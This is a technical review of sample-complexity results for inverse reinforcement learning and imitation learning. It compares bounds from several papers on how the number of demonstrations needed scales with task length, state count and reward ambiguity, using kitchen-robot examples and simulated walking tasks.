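Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the more usual case where the learner has only recordings. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's policy from the data and puts them into the formula for feasible rewards. It then subtracts an amount that is larger where the data are scarce. With high probability, this keeps the estimated reward from exceeding the true one, so training on it doesn't steer the policy toward situations the recordings barely cover.

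If the recordings are complete runs by the expert, the number of demonstrations that suffices is on the order of

H³S·log N/ε²

for small ε. Here log N measures how many choices of V the learner has to consider, and it is at most about S, up to logarithmic factors. This H³ does count demonstrations, but it is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that any method needs that many. The error ε is also different from Metelli and colleagues'. It is an error in the expected return from a state onwards, averaged over the states that the expert visits. That return can be as large as H. If the permitted error is a fixed share of H, two of the three powers cancel, and the sufficient number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to H.

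Zhao and colleagues also consider recordings of someone else's runs in which the expert only labels the actions. On the order of H⁴SC*·log N/ε² recorded runs are then enough, where C* is larger when the recordings cover the important states poorly. They prove that some problems require at least on the order of H²SC*·min(S, A)/ε², so the true exponent of H in this setting lies between 2 and 4 for a fixed ε.

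Averaging over the expert's states makes the task possible with recordings alone, but it weakens the guarantee, because an estimate can score well on this measure and still be badly wrong about a kettle the expert never touched. Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set doesn't identify the expert's reward. In the chain with leftovers, a learner with a model of the kitchen can determine the set exactly from one demonstration, but the set still contains four candidates.

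In an earlier paper, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) set an easier goal, which was to find just one reward, other than the trivial zero reward, that makes the expert's policy optimal. They showed that for a fixed discount factor, on the order of S²·log(SA)/β² samples are enough, where β measures how clearly the expert's actions beat the alternatives. If some alternatives are exactly as good under every feasible reward, β is zero and no finite number of samples guarantees success. The full bound also contains 1/(1−γ)⁴, so doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by about 16. But the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from the start in one step with at least some minimum probability, which is never true of a task with stages. Even if the theorem did apply, any of the four rewards in the chain would meet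 Komanduru and Honorio's goal.

### Learning from an expert's mistakes

Repeated demonstrations are more informative if the expert sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the person in the kitchen decides once, at the start, whether to do the job, and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2, where β now measures the randomness of the person's choices. If only serving the tea is valued, the job is worth 0.7 points after subtracting effort, and the person refuses about once in 34 days. If clearing out the leftovers is valued too, the job is worth 1.7 points and the person refuses about once in 4,900 days. After 100 days without a refusal, the reward that values only serving the tea looks unlikely, since it would produce such a streak only 5% of the time. This inference holds only if the learner knows β and the person chooses this way.

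Even unlimited data from a noisy expert leave some ambiguity. If the expert's policy π maximises the discounted return plus a bonus for randomness with weight λ, the rewards that fit it are

r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. The penalty term has gone, because the probability of each action now shows how much worse it is than the others. But there is still one free number for every state.

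Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Four times as many demonstrations therefore halve the error. In a task without random outcomes, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if the expert follows the assumed model exactly. This measure of error counts a change in the weights only to the extent that it would change the expert's behaviour. If a combination of weights has no effect on behaviour in that environment, no number of demonstrations will reveal it.

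### Watching the expert in a different environment

Watching the expert in a changed environment can provide information that repeating the same demonstration can't. In the tea example, the learner could watch the person on a day when the guest already has tea. If the person does nothing, they value only serving. If they stop after removing the leftovers, they value that stage but not heating. If they go on to heat a cup, the learner can watch them on another day, when the microwave is broken, to see whether they also value removing the leftovers for its own sake. For a chain of k stages, the learner needs at most k−1 altered situations to identify the valued stages, provided that the expert knows about each change and responds optimally. For k = 10, that means up to 9 extra demonstrations.

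Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant if the experts are noisy in the way just described. Both experts have the same reward, so the learner can set the two versions of the formula equal to each other. This gives S·A linear equations in 2S unknowns, the values of v in each environment. The reward can be recovered up to the constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2S−1, which leaves one degree of freedom. In a grid with 100 cells, watching one expert whose moves went astray with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.2 was enough. Two experts in the same grid who differed only in their discount factors were also enough.

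These results assume that the learner knows both policies exactly. They also fail if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A person may enjoy sunny days, but because they can't cause them, their behaviour won't show this preference in any environment. The learner can still act well without knowing it. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the full reward, but once they had observed four experts in different winds, any reward that fitted all four produced optimal behaviour in a new wind.

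*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which environments to show the expert. It suits a laboratory where moving objects or changing their weight costs much less than paying a skilled operator. The algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment in which behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and the expert gives a demonstration there.

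Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss of return across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The amount of information the warm-up must collect contains a factor of H⁴, so the guarantee could start very late for a long task. But in the experiments, the algorithm usually did at least as well without a warm-up.

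They tested it on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. Without the warm-up, the method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes are informative because, like the broken microwave, they show what the expert does when the main reward is out of reach.

In another of their experiments, a learned reward transferred better than a copied policy only when the learner had seen the expert in varied environments. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, IRL lost more return in the worst of 1,000 new environments than behaviour cloning did, 0.24 against 0.20. Choosing the demonstration environments actively reduced IRL's loss to 0.13. The environments were small and simulated, and the learner knew how random the artificial experts were. Return in a new environment can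 also depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part of the loss.

### Choosing a reward when the ambiguity remains

Often the learner has only one environment to learn from and must narrow down the possible rewards by assumption. One option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied randomly. Demonstrations from two experts were not enough to identify a general reward, but they were enough to identify it exactly under this assumption, with three known features.

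Other simplifications can make the inferred rewards more sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state, and the expert chooses an action that leads to outcome X 51% of the time over one that leads to it 50% of the time. The expert must then like X at least as much as the alternative outcome. But a learner that estimates the first probability at 49% will conclude the opposite. Metelli and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a tiny error in the transition probabilities can drastically change the set of state-only rewards that fit the demonstrations. If the reward could also depend on the action, a small adjustment to the action's reward would compensate for the error.

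Using several demonstrators can also narrow the set of possible reward functions, even if the demonstrators are imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for people whose degree of suboptimality is known.

When many rewards are consistent with the demonstrations, the learner still has to choose one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many IRL algorithms in effect choose an arbitrary feasible reward, which may not be the right one. A learner could instead minimise its loss under the worst-case feasible reward, but this is hard to compute and can lead to overly cautious behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli use the centroid, an average of the feasible rewards. They weight the rewards so that, before seeing any data,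 every deterministic policy is equally likely to be the expert's. The more common choice, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others.

For an optimal expert who never randomises, the centroid turns out to be very simple. In states that the expert visits, it pays 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. In states missing from the data, their algorithm pays the same amount for every action. To recover the centroid exactly with probability 1−δ, it is enough to have

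log(number of states the expert visits/δ) / p

demonstrations, where p is the chance that a run includes the rarest of those states. If the expert visits 300 states and the rarest appears in one run out of ten, 87 demonstrations suffice for 95% confidence. The number of steps matters only indirectly, since a longer task may have more states or rarer ones.

Estimating the centroid takes so few demonstrations because it doesn't require working out what the expert wanted. In the chain with leftovers, the centroid assigns the same reward to every step of the demonstrated run, whichever stages the person cared about. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement actions in small grid simulations, a learner trained on the centroid still tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. Averaging over everything the expert might have wanted therefore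 produces something close to behaviour cloning.

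## How many demonstrations does a longer task need in the worst case?

Matching the expert's return is easier than recovering the feasible reward set, which in the worst case takes on the order of H³ queries for a task of H steps. To match the return, a learner only has to know what to do in the states it reaches. But a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake and more steps in which to lose reward afterward.

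Most theorems on this question assume that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 point, so the maximum return over H steps is H. They measure the imitation gap in points, which can make long tasks look harder than they are. A gap of 30 points is the entire maximum return in a 30-step task but 3% of it in a 1,000-step task. It helps to divide each bound by H, which expresses the gap as a share of the maximum return.

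### Compounding error

Suppose a robot that copies an expert picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and never earns anything again after its first wrong action. If that mistake comes at step t, the robot loses the remaining H−t+1 points. The first mistake comes at exactly that step with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), so the expected loss is

ε·H + ε(1−ε)·(H−1) + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1)·1 ≤ min{H, εH²}.

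With ε = 1/1,000, the robot loses about 41 points in a 300-step task and 149 points in a 600-step task. Doubling the length multiplies the loss by 3.6, close to the fourfold increase in H². If the robot lost only one point per mistake and then recovered, it would lose εH, which is 0.3 points in the shorter task and 0.6 in the longer one.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the gap is at most εH², or εH as a share of the maximum return, for any policy that disagrees with a deterministic expert at an average rate of ε in the states the expert visits. The gap is also at most εH of the maximum if the robot earns just one point, for hot tea at the end, because the chance of at least one mistake in H steps is at most εH.

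This result takes ε as given, so it doesn't determine how many demonstrations a learner needs. Ross and Bagnell also described a task on which a learner with error rate ε loses on the order of εH². But Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning solves that task perfectly after a single demonstration.

### Matching totals instead of actions

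The earliest counts for IRL avoid ε altogether. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching compares the learner's feature totals with the expert's. Suppose there are d features, each between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a proof that the learner comes within G points of the expert, with probability at least 1−δ, if it has

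N ≥ 2d/(G(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ)

demonstrations. If the discounted total of a feature is multiplied by 1−γ, it lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then limits the chance that the average over N runs is off by more than τ to 2·exp(−2τ²N). Abbeel and Ng need all d averages to be accurate at once, to within τ = (1−γ)G/(2√d). They add up the d chances of failure, set the sum equal to δ and solve for N. This uses up half of the permitted gap, and the other half allows the algorithm to stop before the match is perfect.

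The maximum return here is 1/(1−γ), so the permitted gap as a share of the maximum is x = G(1−γ). The number of demonstrations is then (2d/x²)·log(2d/δ), which does not depend on the length of the task if x is fixed. With 10 features, a 10% gap and 95% confidence, the theorem's bound is about 12,000 demonstrations. Longer tasks do need longer recordings. A recording that misses at most 1% of the maximum return must last about 460 steps for γ = 0.99 and 4,600 for γ = 0.999.

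In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reduced the dependence on the number of features. Their count is

N ≥ 2/(G′(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ),

where G′ is at most a third of the permitted gap. The factor d now appears only inside the logarithm. When the weights add up to 1, the error in the return cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature, so there is no need to shrink the tolerance as features are added. Because of the smaller G′, this count is lower only for more than 9 features. For 10 features it is about 10,800 instead of 12,000, and for 64 features about 14,000 instead of 100,000. Syed and Schapire believe that the same saving applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the difference probably comes from the analysis.

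Compounding error doesn't appear in either count because both algorithms plan with full knowledge of the transition probabilities. They evaluate a policy by its totals over whole runs, and a policy that drifts off course gets the wrong totals.

The counts are also very pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid, with one feature for each of 64 square regions and a 30% chance that a move would fail. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in cells it had seen in the demonstrations, and moved randomly elsewhere, needed far more.

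The harder problem is knowing which features the expert cares about. An engineer who doesn't know can use a separate feature for every state and action, but d is then very large. For a task with S states, A actions and a fixed horizon, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gap of Abbeel and Ng's method at most on the order of H√(SA/N). As a share of the maximum, this is √(SA/N), which still does not contain H but guarantees nothing until there are more demonstrations than state-action pairs.

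### What recordings alone can achieve

Rajaraman and colleagues use no features and ask how well any learner can do in a task with S states when it has only N recordings. The expert may follow a different rule at every step, so a recording of what the expert did in the doorway at step 10 gives no information about what to do there at step 11.

Behaviour cloning copies the expert wherever a recording shows the current state at the current step, so it can go wrong only in states that no recording shows at that step. If the expert reaches a state with probability p, all N recordings miss it with probability (1−p)^N, and it adds at most p(1−p)^N to the error rate. Common states add little because some recording almost certainly shows them. Very rare states add little because the robot hardly ever meets them. The worst states are those that turn up about once in N runs, and even they add no more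 than 4/(9N). Summing over all S states gives an error rate of at most order S/N, and substituting this for ε in εH² gives

imitation gap ≤ order of SH²/N, or SH/N as a share of the maximum return.

With a fixed number of demonstrations, doubling the task's length can quadruple the gap in points. Doubling the number of demonstrations as well is enough to keep the gap at the same share of the maximum score.

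Rajaraman and colleagues show that an expert who randomises adds at most a factor of log N, even though the learner then has to estimate probabilities. A learner that picks at random from the actions recorded for its current state does as well as the expert, on average over the possible sets of recordings, until it reaches a state that isn't in any recording.

No other method can improve on SH²/N in the worst case. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task in which every wrong action leads to a dead end with no reward. After a right action, the next state is drawn at random from one common state and S−2 rare states that each have probability 1/(N+1). At any given step, each rare state has about a 37% chance of being absent from all N recordings. A learner that reaches a state absent from the recordings at that step can only guess, and this can happen at any of the H steps.

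This construction fails when demonstrations are very scarce. With 50 states and 20 demonstrations, the probabilities of the rare states would add up to 48/21, which is more than 1. *World Action Planner* (2026) gives a version that works for any number of demonstrations, with a lower bound capped at H, the most any policy can lose. It also extends the result to learning several tasks. If the expert behaves differently in each task, K demonstrations of C tasks provide an average of only K/C per task, so 1,000 demonstrations covering 20 tasks may provide only 50 for each.

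Letting the learner ask the expert questions doesn't help in the worst-case task. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the learner act and has the expert label each state it reaches with the action to take. But once the learner departs from the expert's action, it is stuck in the dead end, where the expert's advice is useless. The learner gets the most information by following the advice at every step, which produces another demonstration.

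Noise in the expert's actions increases the worst-case requirement. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies an expert whose actions are randomly corrupted at a fixed rate, while the learner tries to match the uncorrupted behaviour. Even if the learner can consult this expert during its own runs, the number of runs it needs for a fixed gap grows at least in proportion to H in the worst case.

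### Using knowledge of the dynamics

The dead end in the worst-case task makes mistakes permanent. In many tasks a robot could recover if it knew how, but recordings of a competent expert rarely show how to recover. A learner that also knows the transition probabilities can work this out for itself. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called MIMIC-MD for this situation:

1. Shuffle the demonstrations and split them into two halves.
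2. Commit to copying the expert in every state and step that the first half shows.
3. In the second half, find the runs that at some point enter a state missing from the first half. Record how often each state and action occurs from that point on.
4. Among the policies that keep the commitment in step 2, choose the one whose behaviour after entering unfamiliar states comes closest to those frequencies, using the transition probabilities to calculate what each policy would do.

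Suppose none of the first 50 recordings shows the cup at the edge of the counter, but two of the other 50 do, and both end with the cup safely in the microwave. The algorithm looks for actions at the counter's edge that also get the cup to the microwave. Choosing a policy by maximum likelihood would not favor those actions, because all policies that agree with the recordings make the recordings equally probable, whatever the policies do in situations the recordings don't show. The worst of these policies can lose on the order of SH²/N.

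With known dynamics and a deterministic expert, the gap of MIMIC-MD is at most on the order of

min{H√(S/N), SH^1.5/N}, or min{√(S/N), S√H/N} as a share.

The first term is the error of a learner that matches frequencies over entire runs. Estimating how often the expert visits each of S states from N runs gives an error of about √(S/N) at each step, or H√(S/N) over H steps. The second term comes from matching only the unfamiliar part. By step t, the chance of having entered an unfamiliar state is at most about St/N, so the frequencies to be estimated add up to St/N instead of 1. This reduces the error at step t to √(S/N)·√(St/N) = S√t/N, and summing over all steps gives SH^1.5/N.

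The follow-up paper *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) connects this algorithm to IRL. MIMIC-MD solves the same kind of min-max problem as GAIL but uses a better estimate of the expert's return under each reward. The follow-up also shows that the problem is solvable in time polynomial in S, A and H, which the 2020 paper had left in doubt.

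Methods that only match frequencies can waste information in the recordings. Suppose the expert starts on the left side of the kitchen in half of all runs, but by chance in only 40 of 100 recordings. The learner will also start there half the time. If it always copies the expert's action there, it takes that action in 50% of all runs, compared with 40% of the recordings. If it instead copies the expert in 40% of all runs and does something else in the other 10%, the total mismatch is the same. Frequency matching therefore does not favor the expert's action, even though the recordings show it. MIMIC-MD avoids this through the commitment in step 2.

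Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen by finding tasks on which an adversarial method that measures mismatch in this way has a gap on the order of H√(S/N). In those tasks the learner stays in its starting state for the whole run. Behaviour cloning falls short only when it starts in a state that no recording shows, so its gap is at most on the order of SH/N. With many demonstrations, it therefore does better than the adversarial method.

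A similar task limits how well any learner can do, even with known dynamics. The state never changes during a run, so a learner that starts in a state missing from the demonstrations may lose the reward from every step. The probability of such a start is on the order of S/N, so the gap can be SH/N, or S/N as a share of the maximum total reward.

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues proved a second limit of H^1.5/N, or √H/N as a share, for tasks with at least three states. Suppose a robot in a corridor has a 1/N chance at each step of reaching a junction. One turn leads to a room that gives a point at every remaining step and the other to a room that gives none, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The expert's choice of turn follows no pattern across steps. In N recordings, more than a third of the steps have no visit to the junction, so the learner has to guess the expert's choice at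 those steps. Wrong guesses in opposite directions partly cancel, leaving an error of about √H/N in the chance of ending in the room that gives points. Over all H steps, this adds up to H^1.5/N. An optimal expert would always choose the room that gives points, so assuming optimality can sometimes reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

The proof requires N to be at least 6H, so with constants set to 1, the limit matters only when the permitted gap is below about 1/(6√H) of the maximum, or 1% for a 300-step task. With two states, the growth is close to H/N.

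### The bounds in numbers

To compare the bounds, suppose S = 50, the learner may lose 10% of the maximum return, and all unstated constants and logarithms equal 1. Behaviour cloning then needs SH/0.1 = 500H demonstrations. Matching frequencies with known dynamics needs S/0.1² = 5,000, and MIMIC-MD needs the smaller of 5,000 and 500√H.

| Steps, H | Behaviour cloning | Frequency matching, known dynamics | MIMIC-MD, known dynamics | Minimum for any method, known dynamics |
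|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 500 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

The pattern across rows is more reliable than the exact numbers. Keeping the constants from the derivation would make the behaviour cloning counts about 4.5 times smaller, but they would still grow in proportion to H. The counts in the known-dynamics columns stop growing by H = 100. With a smaller permitted gap, they level off later and at a higher number. With a 1% gap, MIMIC-MD's count keeps rising until H = 10,000, where it reaches 500,000.

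All these figures are for the hardest tasks with 50 states, and there are tasks on which neither behaviour cloning nor adversarial imitation gets worse as the task gets longer. The figures also assume that the expert's rule may change at every step, so a 1,000-step task can contain up to 50,000 separate choices to learn. If the expert always did the same thing in the same state, there would be only 50.

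Even half a million demonstrations is far fewer than the number of practice runs that ordinary reinforcement learning can need to learn from the true reward. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a worst-case gap of √(H³SA/N) for reinforcement learning, where N now counts practice runs. With four actions and the same 10% gap, it needs 20,000H runs, which is 40 times the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs. Practice runs are usually much easier to collect than demonstrations, though.

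Assuming known dynamics also leaves out the practice most learners need to discover them. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives lower bounds on both demonstrations and practice. The number of demonstrations must be at least on the order of σ²/G², where σ² is the variance of the expert's return and G is the permitted gap. Dividing σ and G by H doesn't change this ratio, so if the expert's return typically varies by 20% of the maximum and the permitted gap is 10%, the minimum is on the order of four demonstrations at any task length. When demonstrations are few, the minimum amount of practice grows with the number of models of the environment that the learner has to tell apart.

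### Demonstrations without actions

A video of someone making tea shows where the cup goes but not the commands that would make a robot's arm do the same. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, prove that a learner without access to the expert's actions needs at least on the order of

W²H²/G²

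samples of the expert's behaviour, even with unlimited practice. Here H stands for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and W is the largest allowed size of the reward weights. The maximum return is about WH, so the bound is 1/x² for a gap of x as a share. It doesn't grow with length either.

The proof uses a task with one good state and one bad state. The expert spends 50% + x of its time in the good state, where x is small, and telling that share from an even split takes about 1/x² observations. If the learner could see the actions of a deterministic expert, the number needed would grow only as 1/x. When x is 10%, 1/x² is 10 times as large as 1/x, and when x is 1%, it is 100 times as large. The samples are single states drawn independently from the expert's runs, so their number is not a count of whole videos.

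In this setting, the learner has to practice. Moulin and colleagues show that even with unlimited expert data, it needs a number of practice runs at least on the order of H²/G² times the number of features that describe the environment. The data may show which states are good, but the learner still has to find out which actions lead to them.

### How sub-tasks multiply the states

The number of sub-tasks affects these bounds through S rather than as a separate term, because the state has to record which sub-tasks are finished. If k sub-tasks have a fixed order, there are only about k possible stages of progress. If the robot may do them in any order, any subset could be finished, so there are up to 2^k, which for ten sub-tasks is 1,024 instead of about 10.

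Suppose each sub-task takes 100 steps and involves 50 physical situations, such as positions of the robot and the cup. With the same 10% gap and constants of 1, the bounds give:

| Task | States, S | Steps, H | Behaviour cloning | Known dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-task | 50 | 100 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten in a fixed order | 500 | 1,000 | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Ten in any order | 51,200 | 1,000 | 512 million | 5.1 million |

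When the sub-tasks come in a fixed order, S and H both grow in proportion to k, so the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows with k². The number needed with known dynamics no longer depends on H here, but it still grows with S, so adding sub-tasks raises it.

The table's counts are too high for an expert who works consistently. In the derivation for behaviour cloning, a state matters only at the steps where the expert might reach it. An expert who always does the sub-tasks in the same order never enters most of the 1,024 combinations. If each stage also starts at the same time in every run, about 50 situations are possible at any one step, and the count for ten sub-tasks falls from 5 million to 500,000. Asking the operator to keep to one order and a steady pace can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the robot may not have learned what to do if the sub-tasks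 are partly finished in some other order.

A good set of features avoids this growth without restricting the expert. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's method depends on neither the size of the state space nor the complexity of the expert's policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, one for completing each sub-task, the theorem's bound is about 12,000 demonstrations whether the order is fixed or free. The learner still has to plan over all 1,024 combinations, so a free order requires more computation or practice.

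## When does task length stop mattering?

Experiments with simulated walking robots often don't show the growth with task length that the worst-case bounds allow. In runs of up to 1,000 steps, Ho and Ermon found that GAIL could nearly match the expert after a single demonstration, while behaviour cloning could not. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. They argue that IRL avoids the compounding errors of methods that fit one action at a time because it learns a reward that ranks whole runs. This doesn't explain how one demonstration can be enough when that demonstration leaves most states unseen.

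Xu and colleagues studied the puzzle on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. They used an adversarial method called TV-AIL, which looks for the policy whose visits to each state and action at each step differ least from the recordings. With one demonstration, the average imitation gaps over five repetitions were:

| Steps, H | Behaviour cloning | TV-AIL |
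|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

A negative gap means the learner did better than the expert. TV-AIL's gaps show no trend and are about as small as the variation between repetitions. Behaviour cloning did well in 100-step runs, but its gap more than quadrupled between 500 and 1,000 steps. Even with ten demonstrations, it lost about 1,400 points in a 1,000-step run. The experts here were trained policies, which behave more consistently than people.

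### How a fall reveals the right action

If Hopper makes a bad enough mistake, it falls and earns nothing for the rest of the run. Xu and colleagues built a simplified task with the same property, in which every state is either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 point and leads at random to another good state. Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state, and no action leads back to a good one. Rajaraman and colleagues used a task with this structure to prove the H² bound for learning from recordings alone.

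Suppose a walking robot's runs each last two steps. It is equally likely to start on its left or right foot. One of its two actions keeps it upright and the other makes it fall. If it stays upright, it is equally likely to be on either foot at the second step. There are two demonstrations, and both happen to start on the left foot. At the second step, one is on the left foot and the other is on the right.

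Behaviour cloning has no data for runs that start on the right foot, so it picks its first action at random. It falls at the first step in a quarter of all runs and loses 2 points each time, so the average gap is 0.5 points.

TV-AIL does better because it also considers where its first action leads. Let p be the probability that it picks the right action when it starts on the right foot. The mismatch with the recordings at the first step is 1 whatever p is, because the robot starts on the right foot half the time and the recordings never do. At the second step, the robot is on each foot with probability 0.25(1+p), compared with 0.5 in the recordings. It is on the floor with probability 0.5(1−p), compared with 0. The total mismatch is therefore

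1 + 2·[0.5 − 0.25(1+p)] + 0.5(1−p) = 2 − p,

which is smallest when p = 1. TV-AIL learns the right action for a situation that no demonstration showed, because the other action would put it on the floor, where the expert never was.

Xu and colleagues extend this argument backwards from the end of a run of any length. Every action except the last affects whether the robot is on the floor later, so one demonstration is enough for TV-AIL to get the first H−1 steps right. It can go wrong only at the last step, because no later step would reveal a mistake there. The gap is therefore at most 1 point at any H, and with many demonstrations it shrinks in proportion to √(S/N).

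In a task with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions, TV-AIL trained on one demonstration lost 0.69 points over 100 steps and 0.71 over 2,000. Behaviour cloning had to guess in 18 of the 19 good states, so it earned about 1 point on average before falling into the bad state, whatever the task length. Other adversarial methods, including GAIL and Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, did about as well as TV-AIL.

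Older analyses could not explain these results because they bound the gap by the error in estimating how often the expert visits each state. For H = 1,000, TV-AIL's error was 1,895 out of a possible 2,000, yet it lost less than a point.

The proof assumes known transition probabilities, so in practice the learner needs fewer demonstrations but more environment steps. Training must also come close to the best possible match. If it leaves a mismatch of ε, the bound on the gap grows in proportion to ε/c, where c is the lowest probability of getting from one good state to another at a later step.

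The theorem also requires that any good state can follow any other in a single step. This is a rough approximation for walking but false for making tea, since the cup can't move from the shelf to the microwave in one step. The theorem helps explain why a 1,000-step walk can be easy to imitate, but it doesn't cover a task with ten stages.

The argument fails completely if actions don't affect later states. Suppose a robot spends each run stirring one of several soups, and earns a point for each stir in the right direction for that soup. A wrong stir doesn't change the soup or end the run, so the robot can't learn anything about earlier steps from later ones, and the task splits into H separate problems. Xu and colleagues used tasks like this to prove the H√(S/N) gap for adversarial methods, and with fewer demonstrations than states, the gap can be on the order of H. They expect such tasks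 to be rare in practice. The gap doesn't grow with H as a share of the maximum return, so longer runs still don't require more demonstrations.

### Behaviour cloning without a length penalty

Behaviour cloning can also avoid the penalty for length, without any practice in the environment. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning by maximum likelihood, which engineers also call minimising the log loss. They assume that the total reward for a run is between 0 and R, and that the set of candidate policies, Π, includes the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1−δ,

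imitation gap ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The number of steps does not appear in the bound because the proof counts runs that contain a mistake, rather than individual mistakes. Let q be the probability that the learner and the expert choose different actions at least once in a run. The learner loses at most R in such a run and nothing in the others, so the gap is at most qR. The two policies behave identically until they first disagree, so q is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. The demonstrations therefore give direct evidence about the learner's own runs. The older analysis starts from the average error per step in the expert's states and must multiply it by H to account for the learner drifting away from those states.

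A simple case shows why the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on H. Suppose there are a million deterministic candidate policies. A candidate with q of at least 10% has at most a 0.9^N chance of agreeing with all N demonstrations. The chance that at least one such candidate agrees with them all is at most 1,000,000 × 0.9^N, which is below 5% for N = 160. This holds whether each demonstration has 30 steps or 3,000.

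The log loss extends the result to policies that randomise, and it makes cloning less sensitive to incomplete training. If training instead minimises the share of wrong actions and stops with an excess error of ε, the gap can be on the order of RHε, whereas with the log loss a training error of ε adds only on the order of Rε.

The number of steps, H, can still affect how many demonstrations are needed, through the size of the policy class Π. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 4^50 deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, but 4^(50H) if the rule may change from step to step. The logarithm of the class size is 69 with a fixed rule and 69H with a changing one. To guarantee a gap of at most 10% of R with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 5,800 demonstrations at any length if the policy uses one rule throughout. If the rule may change, as in the H² bound, it requires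 about 1.7 million at 300 steps. Foster and colleagues point out that almost all imitation learning experiments share one set of parameters across steps, for example by using the same neural network.

When each step can earn up to one point, no method for policies shared in this way can do better than a gap on the order of H/N in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove this with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and the result holds even if the learner knows the transition probabilities and can ask the expert questions. As a share of the maximum return, the gap is on the order of 1/N, so IRL has no length penalty left to remove on these tasks. If the expert randomises, the gap can shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, but it still doesn't depend on H when R is fixed.

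### More steps, or more to learn

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks they could make longer without making them harder. They used Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots down enemies. The experts were trained neural networks that acted deterministically. Each learner started with new random weights but had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The researchers varied the task length H from 50 to 500 and rescaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every length.

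For a given number of demonstrations, the gap in Walker2d was largely the same at every length. In BeamRider, it was somewhat smaller for longer runs. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because a longer recording contains more examples of what to do.

These results are consistent with behaviour cloning's failure on Hopper, though the two look very different. The theorem only gives an upper bound on the gap, and with one demonstration that bound is higher than the maximum return. A learner with so little data can do well in 100-step runs because it has few chances to fall, then get worse as runs become longer, until it falls in nearly all of them.

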